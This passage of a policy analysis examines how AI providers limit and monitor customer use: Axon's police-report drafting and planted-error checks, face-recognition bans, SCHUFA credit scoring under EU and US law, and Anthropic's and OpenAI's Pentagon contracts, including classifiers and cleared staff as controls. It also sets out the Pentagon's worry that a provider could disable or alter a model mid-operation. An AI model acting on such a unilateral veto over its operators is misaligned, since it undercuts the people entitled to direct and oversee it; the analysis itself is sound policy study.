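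Axon offers police departments optional checks, such as inserting obvious errors that the officer must remove or requiring a minimum amount of editing. An officer who removes a planted error has at least looked at the page, but may not have compared the rest of the report with the recording. A minimum amount of editing is also a poor test, because officers can meet it by swapping a few adjectives, and a careful officer may find nothing to change.

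Draft One did not keep the first draft of a report, which would be the best evidence of what an officer changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized this design in a July 2025 investigation. The software's log could show that an officer had used the tool, but nobody could compare the model's words with the officer's. An officer could blame the software for an error in a report, and there would be no draft to check. An Axon product manager had said the company deleted drafts by design, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

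In its defense, Axon says that the officer remains responsible for the report, and that the signed version and the original recording are both kept. The recording gives this use of AI an advantage over most others, because a lawyer can check quotations against it. But it can't show whether a mistaken sentence came from the model or the officer, or whether the officer checked anything. Checking every report against hours of video would also take far more time than comparing two drafts.

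California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose that AI helped write it, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. The department must also record who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on. The law doesn't specify how carefully officers must review reports, but it preserves evidence that a court or auditor could use to assess how carefully they did. A department could also search for officers who submit hundreds of drafts unchanged.

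The case for accepting these risks depends mostly on saving time, and the evidence on whether the software does so is mixed. Some officers say it drafts in seconds what used to take them half an hour. But in a randomized trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, by Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), AI assistance did not significantly reduce the time officers spent on reports. Checking a draft properly may take up some of the time saved by not writing it. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police that they would not accept reports written with AI.

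### Why some providers refuse police customers

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering face recognition to US police. Amazon announced a one-year pause and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police departments until a national law governed it. In 2024, Microsoft also barred the use of its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition by or for US police.

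Before the pause, Amazon recommended that police act only on matches with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. But a sheriff's office in Oregon, the best-known police customer at the time, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a confidence threshold. Unlike that recommendation, a ban on police customers doesn't depend on what detectives do with the results.

These bans are narrow. Microsoft barred police from using its OpenAI models to recognize faces, but Axon could still use them to write police reports. Amazon's terms apply to police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. A ban on police customers alone might also fail to cover a group like Project NOLA, which is not a police department. Microsoft's wording, which bans use "by or for" police, handles that case better.

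Anthropic goes much further. It bans using its models to suggest law enforcement decisions, and it also bans using them for face recognition, predictive policing or monitoring in police investigations. This second rule applies to any user, so it would cover a nonprofit that sends alerts to police. It covers both live tracking and analysis of data collected earlier, unless the person has consented.

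A ban this broad also prevents useful work. Suppose a detective wants a model to compare a suspect's phone records with the time of an attack. This check might have cleared Gatlin before his arrest, but Anthropic's policy appears to forbid it because the model would be analyzing his movements without his consent. A defense lawyer could ask for the same analysis with Gatlin's permission, but by then he might already be in jail.

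The policy isn't entirely clear either. It doesn't mention police reports. A draft that only records what happened during an arrest arguably doesn't suggest a decision, but one that describes the suspect as matching the thief gives a prosecutor a reason to file charges. Anthropic also bans any law enforcement application that "impairs the liberty" of a person. Taken literally, that could cover almost any software that helps police make a lawful arrest.

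Refusing to sell to police does not stop them from using AI. Police arrested Gatlin, Vernau and several others after Amazon and Microsoft had left the market. Clearview AI and other specialist vendors still sell face recognition to police, and *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, 2026) describes a US Department of Homeland Security plan to give it to local forces. The bans may have slowed adoption, but a provider that leaves the market can no longer require something like Detroit's forms as a condition of sale.

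Even so, the case for banning face recognition is strong, because a provider can recognize the use from the request and wrongful matches have put innocent people in jail. A ban would also do little harm to police work if police can buy a similar tool elsewhere. The case is weaker for general work with documents, where a model might help find evidence that clears a suspect. For report writing, a provider could instead require police to keep the first draft, as California does. The provider could build that requirement into the software, which it couldn't do with a promise to review drafts carefully.

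## Credit: when a score becomes the decision

Credit reference agencies tell lenders how likely someone is to repay and leave the decision to the lender, much as face recognition vendors leave the arrest to the detective. But under EU law, if a lender refuses almost everyone with a low score, the agency itself has made an automated decision about those people.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit reference agency. It says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv). SCHUFA compares each person with others who have similar characteristics, calculates the probability that the person will pay, and supplies that score to banks and other businesses.

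A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court records as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

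Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person is entitled to safeguards, which normally include human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

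The CJEU found in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22. The word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

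The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it either because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of how much banks relied on the score. It didn't need to investigate how banks actually used scores, and it didn't say how much reliance is enough. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" is enough, but a bank that refuses 70 percent of them might or might not be drawing strongly on the score.

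### How a customer's conduct changes the supplier's duties

Suppose two banks buy the same low score from SCHUFA for the same applicant. The first refuses everyone below a cutoff. At the second, officers read the whole file and lend to a third of the people below that cutoff. SCHUFA has done the same work for both banks, but it has clearly made an automated decision only for the first. If the second bank later starts refusing everyone below a cutoff, SCHUFA's legal position changes even though SCHUFA has done nothing differently. FDA's test for medical devices, by contrast, depends on what the maker intends.

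The change matters because Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, and SCHUFA's scoring has to fall under one of them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted the only German provision that might authorize the scoring, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

An Austrian case shows how hard it can be for a supplier to comply. A consumer applied online to the energy company Unsere Wasserkraft and later, represented by the privacy group noyb, complained about both the company and KSV1870, the agency that supplied the score. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), upheld the complaint. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, it prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without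 the complainant's consent. KSV1870 can follow that order only if it knows which of its customers make automated decisions.

### What an agency must explain

In a second case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that the agency failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The next court had to decide what information the agency should give her.

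According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that their score would have passed if they had lived at their address for three years instead of one.

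An agency that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot categorically exclude trade secrets from the right of access. SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a broad outline, which would probably fall short of this standard.

### Who has to prove reliance

A refused applicant can demand this explanation only if the score played a decisive part, and the bank holds the evidence of that. German courts disagreed about who should produce it. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (April 2025), LG Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless the agency shows otherwise. That goes rather far, since a bank may pay for a score and treat it as one of ten inputs.

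Two months later, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that the mere possibility that a score influenced a decision wasn't enough. The appeal court in Munich, OLG München (2025), also expected applicants to show specifically that a decision about them rested mainly on the score. In January 2026, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) limited Article 22 to decisions that take effect without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This limit is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, where a bank always stood between the score and the refusal, unless a bank that merely follows the score doesn't count as taking responsibility.

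Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on October 21, 2026, that it will presume a score was decisive if applicants show that a company received the score and made an unfavorable decision at around the same time (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). The court sent four cases back for a new hearing, so SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now. But if the applicants have a claim, the information SCHUFA gave them in 2023 was inadequate.

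That information consisted of tables of scores, ratings and risk assessments for each type of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man's letter, in which the probabilities SCHUFA had sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. The letter didn't explain the difference, and he couldn't have used the numbers to find a mistake.

Pfitzer, a lawyer, thinks the ruling makes proof considerably easier, while Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, sees higher hurdles for consumers. Both can be right, because applicants no longer have to prove what happened inside the bank but do have to point to an unfavorable decision. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people get transparency only after a score has hurt them. This is a drawback of a test based on effects, because someone who wants to understand a poor score before applying for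 a mortgage has a weaker claim than someone whom a bank has already refused.

Newer EU law on consumer credit requires less of the applicant. Under a 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, a consumer can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing doesn't determine the outcome. In Germany, the bill to implement the directive also came to include a proposed rule on scoring, section 37a of the federal data protection law. In February 2026, Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's trade association, supported the aim but complained that the draft still didn't provide legal certainty.

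### Purpose and changed purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from a system's intended purpose. It defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as shown in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank can therefore be the provider of a system that runs on another company's model.

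The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and must assess and reduce its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behavior. Given the experiments on automation bias, a provider would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't foresee an officer with a long queue accepting recommendations without reading the files. The Act also requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

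A system on the high-risk list is exempt from these rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for deviations from earlier decisions, and preparatory tasks. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing their personal data automatically to evaluate matters such as their economic situation. Credit scoring is profiling, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its score is only preparatory and the bank makes the final decision, and nobody has to measure how much the bank relies on the score.

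Under Article 25, if a company changes the purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, the company becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a lender buys a chat assistant for writing memos and its loan team starts asking the assistant who should get credit, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must supply the information and technical help the lender needs to comply, unless it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

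AI companies thus have a legal reason to restrict purposes in their usage policies, but it favors flat bans. A policy that allows credit recommendations with human review, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, probably isn't a clear statement against high-risk use. Article 25 also does little when human review gradually lapses, because a loan officer who stops reading the files is still using the tool for its original purpose.

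None of these high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law took effect on July 27, as described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for credit scoring and other stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2, 2028.

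Systems already in use by the relevant date also have a grace period, which for most private companies ends only when someone significantly changes the system's design. Officers can stop reading without changing the design, so a lender that installs a credit tool in 2027 could let review decline for years before the high-risk rules apply to the tool.

### Specific reasons under US law

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that denies credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score. The duty applies whether an officer, a formula or a language model made the decision.

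According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons in a denial letter must come from the factors scored if a scoring system made the decision, or from what the person reviewed if a person made it. The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if its relevance isn't obvious to the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) adds that lenders may not pick reasons from the agency's sample form that don't match the real ones. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that lenders are also responsible when another company supplies the model.

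The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The statute and the regulation did not change, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, and applicants can sue if they don't get them. But lenders no longer have the agency's plainest statement that using a complicated model doesn't excuse them from this duty. A replacement looks unlikely because the CFPB's revised policy is to issue guidance only where it is necessary and would reduce compliance burdens, according to Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*.

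### The lender under EU and US law

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applications a day operates in both Germany and the United States. Its AI provider differs from SCHUFA, which is a "controller" under the GDPR because it compiles its own data and chooses its own method. An AI company that processes loan files only on the lender's instructions is normally a "processor", and the duties in Article 22 stay with the lender. A software firm that sells credit recommendations based on its own data and criteria is much closer to SCHUFA.

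Unless an exception applies, the lender violates the GDPR at the fast desk, where an officer clicks "accept" after ten seconds, even though a person approves every denial. The SCHUFA judgment concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning fits here too because the recommendation determines the result. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, companies can't avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

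If a loan officer checks the file for ten minutes before agreeing with the model, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 of the GDPR shouldn't apply. But the lender might have trouble proving this to a court that looked only at how rarely officers override the model.

The summary desk, where software deletes the recommendation before an analyst reads the summary, probably also falls outside Article 22. The AI Act may be stricter, because the model still evaluates each applicant, which looks like profiling even if nobody sees the result. The lender would be safer if it stopped asking the model for a recommendation and limited the summary to facts such as income and existing debts.

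In the United States, the lender must give rejected applicants specific reasons at all three desks. These reasons are especially useful at the summary desk. If the summary leaves out an applicant's second income, a letter that gives "income too low" as the reason lets the applicant notice the mistake. That letter is harder to write at the fast desk, because the officer hasn't read the file and doesn't know the reason. A language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its recommendation. The lender could comply by having someone check the stated reason against the file, but that would use up some of the time the lender saved.

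A US regulator cannot tell from any of this whether the officer reviewed anything. A lender that denies loans automatically can comply with the notice rule if the reasons it gives are accurate. The rule protects applicants against unexplained mistakes, and it works best when the lender has a fact about their finances wrong and they know the correct one.

### Can a supplier measure reliance?

The effect test catches token review that a simple "human in the loop" requirement would allow. The CJEU asked, in effect, whether the score had determined the outcome, not whether a bank employee had signed the refusal. The test also gives suppliers a reason to find out how customers use their scores, because a supplier's duties depend on that use even if the supplier doesn't know about it.

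Suppliers have difficulty finding out how heavily their customers rely on a score, though. In a recent case, a company wrote to Austria's highest administrative court to ask whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". In June 2026, the court restated the CJEU's test, under which the profiling must strongly guide what the third party does (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The test gives suppliers a standard, but it doesn't help them tell which customers meet it.

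A high refusal rate among low scorers shows that the score and the decision agree, but not that the score caused the decision, because some applicants have debts that would have led any bank to refuse them. A credit agency may be able to estimate that rate. German banks report new loans to SCHUFA, so it could see how often a low score is followed by no loan, though some of those applicants will have changed their minds.

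Measuring a score's influence on loan officers requires seeing what they decide without it. The lender could take 200 files on which its model recommends denial and hide the recommendation on a random half. Suppose officers deny 96 of the 100 applications where they see the recommendation. If they also deny 91 of the 100 where they don't, the recommendation makes little difference, and the gap of five could be chance. If they deny only 60, the recommendation changes the outcome for roughly 36 applicants in every 100. The denial rate with the recommendation visible is 96% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to measure the score's influence.

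Even this test gives an average for one group of officers at one time. A bank may follow the score closely for small overdrafts and hardly look at it for mortgages, while Article 22 protects the individual applicant the bank refused. Only the lender can run the test, so a supplier would need the lender's cooperation or audit rights in the contract.

The German presumption is a reasonable response to this problem. A refused applicant can't get evidence from inside the bank, but a supplier can require it before selling the score. A supplier that doesn't want to investigate every customer can also give every applicant the explanation that EU law requires for automated decisions, whether or not the bank relied on the score. But an explanation doesn't exempt the supplier from the prohibition in Article 22. To produce the score lawfully, the supplier needs one of the article's exceptions or a customer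 whose officers really make the decisions.

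## Defense: the Anthropic and OpenAI contracts with the Pentagon

AI providers have less leverage over the US military than a credit agency has over a bank. A credit agency can ask a bank how it makes decisions before selling it a score, but the military keeps much of its work secret and in 2026 stopped accepting limits on lawful uses of the AI it buys. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. OpenAI signed a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" and relies more on technical controls.

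### Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In July 2025, it also received an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Neither side disputed this history, which comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

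The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without human control.

Anthropic set the limit on lethal weapons because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run them and a mistake could be catastrophic. It justified the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI had made things possible that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. For example, an agency might legally buy location records, collect public posts and look up property deeds, and a model could then combine them into a profile of every adult in a city.

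Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit, so it had only the Pentagon's promise to respect them. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once it was deployed. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

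Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26.

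The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in military systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

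Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The episode still matters for any provider whose limits exist only in writing, because asking is one of the few ways it can learn how a customer uses its model, and the Pentagon treated the question as a sign of hostility.

### The argument against a vendor's veto

Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights its wars. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, said a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

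There is also a practical argument against a vendor's usage limits. If a rescue team is using Claude to sort drone footage and a company lawyer decides mid-mission that the work counts as autonomous warfare, the commander can't wait for the two legal departments to agree. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Even if Anthropic always said yes, having to call would put a private company in the chain of command.

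According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware. A supplier might also add conditions late in a project, when the Pentagon might already have built a dozen systems around the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer saw a "very real prospect of new red lines".

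These are good reasons to want a different supplier. They also show a weakness of purpose-based rules, which is that someone has to interpret them. A bank can take a few days to settle a dispute over the meaning of "review", but a military may not have that time.

A limit that both sides know in advance is different from a veto over a particular mission. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The weapons limit resembles a crane's load rating, since a manufacturer can refuse to approve a lift that might topple the crane without taking over the building site. The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly that the law permits too much, and correcting that is normally a job for Congress. But voters may find it harder to hold officials to account if those officials are watching them, so accountability to voters is a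 weaker reason to leave this decision to officials.

None of this explains why the Pentagon had to do more than switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. Two courts then disagreed about whether its harsher response was legal.

### The two court rulings

The Pentagon used two separate laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic brought two cases.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on August 27, 2026. The law at issue, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first.

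The Pentagon's conduct weakened its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying the model only days before he called the company a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but not to impose these penalties.

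The second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the court declined to suspend the label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court gave more weight to the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict" than to one company's financial losses. On September 25, the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

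The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that good intentions don't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't switch the product off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the judges thought the Pentagon couldn't be expected to keep using old versions. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

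Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings are in force. Anthropic won the case about the first label but remains excluded under the second. On October 13, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*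 that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

The majority's reasoning is awkward because it would apply to every provider. They all train their models and decide what the models will refuse, so they can all "manipulate" them in this sense. A provider that controls the servers running its model, as OpenAI does under its agreement, can interfere much more easily than Anthropic could.

### What OpenAI agreed to

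OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day Anthropic was blacklisted. It says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract and claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That claim is plausible for what OpenAI can see and control, but doubtful for what the Pentagon has promised.

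| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
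| Control after deployment | None | OpenAI runs the safety systems in the cloud |
| Provider's view of use | No direct view | Classifiers and security-cleared staff |

The weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, the contract bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions only if they already require a person's approval. OpenAI's public policy is stricter for lenders, which must have a person review their automated credit decisions whether or not the law requires it.

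The surveillance terms were also weak at first. They barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could have allowed monitoring under almost any constraint. On March 2, OpenAI announced an added term that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

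The addition closes an important gap, because an agency can buy location data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. But whether it applies depends on intent. An analyst looking for a foreign spy might buy the records of every phone that passed a naval base, and so collect the movements of 40,000 commuters. The Pentagon could say that it was deliberately tracking one spy and collected the commuters' data incidentally.

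### What the technical controls can catch

OpenAI's models run only in the cloud under this agreement, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. That is a good argument for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker when a model in a data center ranks 500 buildings overnight and sends the coordinates to aircraft in the morning, because a weapon doesn't need a language model on board if its target has already been chosen elsewhere.

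OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests or responses, and can update them. A classifier might well flag a request for profiles of American protesters. But as with loan reviews, it can't detect whether an officer studied a recommended target for an hour or a few seconds.

Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers are the most promising of these controls, because they may see how people actually use the output. An engineer who visits an operations room could notice that nobody opens the supporting images. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop", but hasn't said how many there are, whether they can stop a use, or whom they can tell about a classified breach. They presumably don't approve military operations, because that would give OpenAI the role the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking.

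OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Providers sometimes cut off military customers, as Microsoft did with an Israeli unit in 2025. But under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, a provider considering withdrawal from a project would have to weigh the risk of receiving the same label as Anthropic.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, mainly DoD Directive 3000.09, which was revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

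The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

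"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government has explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. For example, if a dozen missiles arrive within a minute, no sailor can approve each shot from a ship's defensive gun. The captain exercises judgment earlier, by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and checking whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

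The same reasoning can apply to an attack. A commander might send a weapon to search a ten-mile square for two hours and destroy any radar of a certain type. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. If the radar is on a hospital roof, the commander's earlier judgment may not have been enough.

OpenAI's clause applies where policy requires "human control", but the directive requires human judgment. Pentagon lawyers could argue that no policy requires human control of an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews, so the clause doesn't restrict it. OpenAI could reply that the judgment the directive requires is a form of control. The contract's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

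A second gap in the directive is that the senior reviews don't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software that suggests targets for an officer to approve is therefore exempt, even if the officer approves every suggestion.

### Whether the contract can preserve today's policy

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says this wouldn't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

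In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an article for the research lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that a court would read "lawful" in the published language as it is ordinarily meant, which is lawful at the time of the act, not at the date of signing. Lawyers who want to fix the rules at the date of signing use a freezing clause, and the published extracts don't contain one. The contract does cite the directive by its 2023 date, but they read that sentence as a description of current policy, not a promise to keep following it.

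They also cite several Supreme Court cases. In 1871, a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and in 1911 the Court held that the railroad no longer had to honor them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress then abolished those rules, and the new law applied despite the contracts, although the government could owe damages.

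These cases are of limited help because, in both, a later law took away something a contract had promised. OpenAI's problem would arise if the Pentagon relaxed its own policy, which wouldn't prevent the Pentagon from keeping a stricter promise. Although a contract can't stop the law from changing, it can set a limit that doesn't depend on the law.

The objection to the wording is much stronger. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, which most naturally means whatever policy applies at the time. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with a description of the added language as "window dressing".

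The sentence that cites the 2023 directive gives OpenAI a somewhat better argument, since lawyers usually include a date to identify a specific version. But that sentence only requires testing, and doesn't require anyone to approve a strike. Unpublished parts of the contract may also help OpenAI, though the company had every reason to publish its best language.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with a sentence such as "no model may select a person as a target unless an officer has examined the evidence and approved that target". A change in policy would not have altered this limit. The Pentagon would probably have refused to agree to it, because it would have prohibited some lawful uses, and Hegseth's January order was meant to prevent such prohibitions.

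### Lavender and the 20-second check

Even a rule that an officer must approve each target can fail. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

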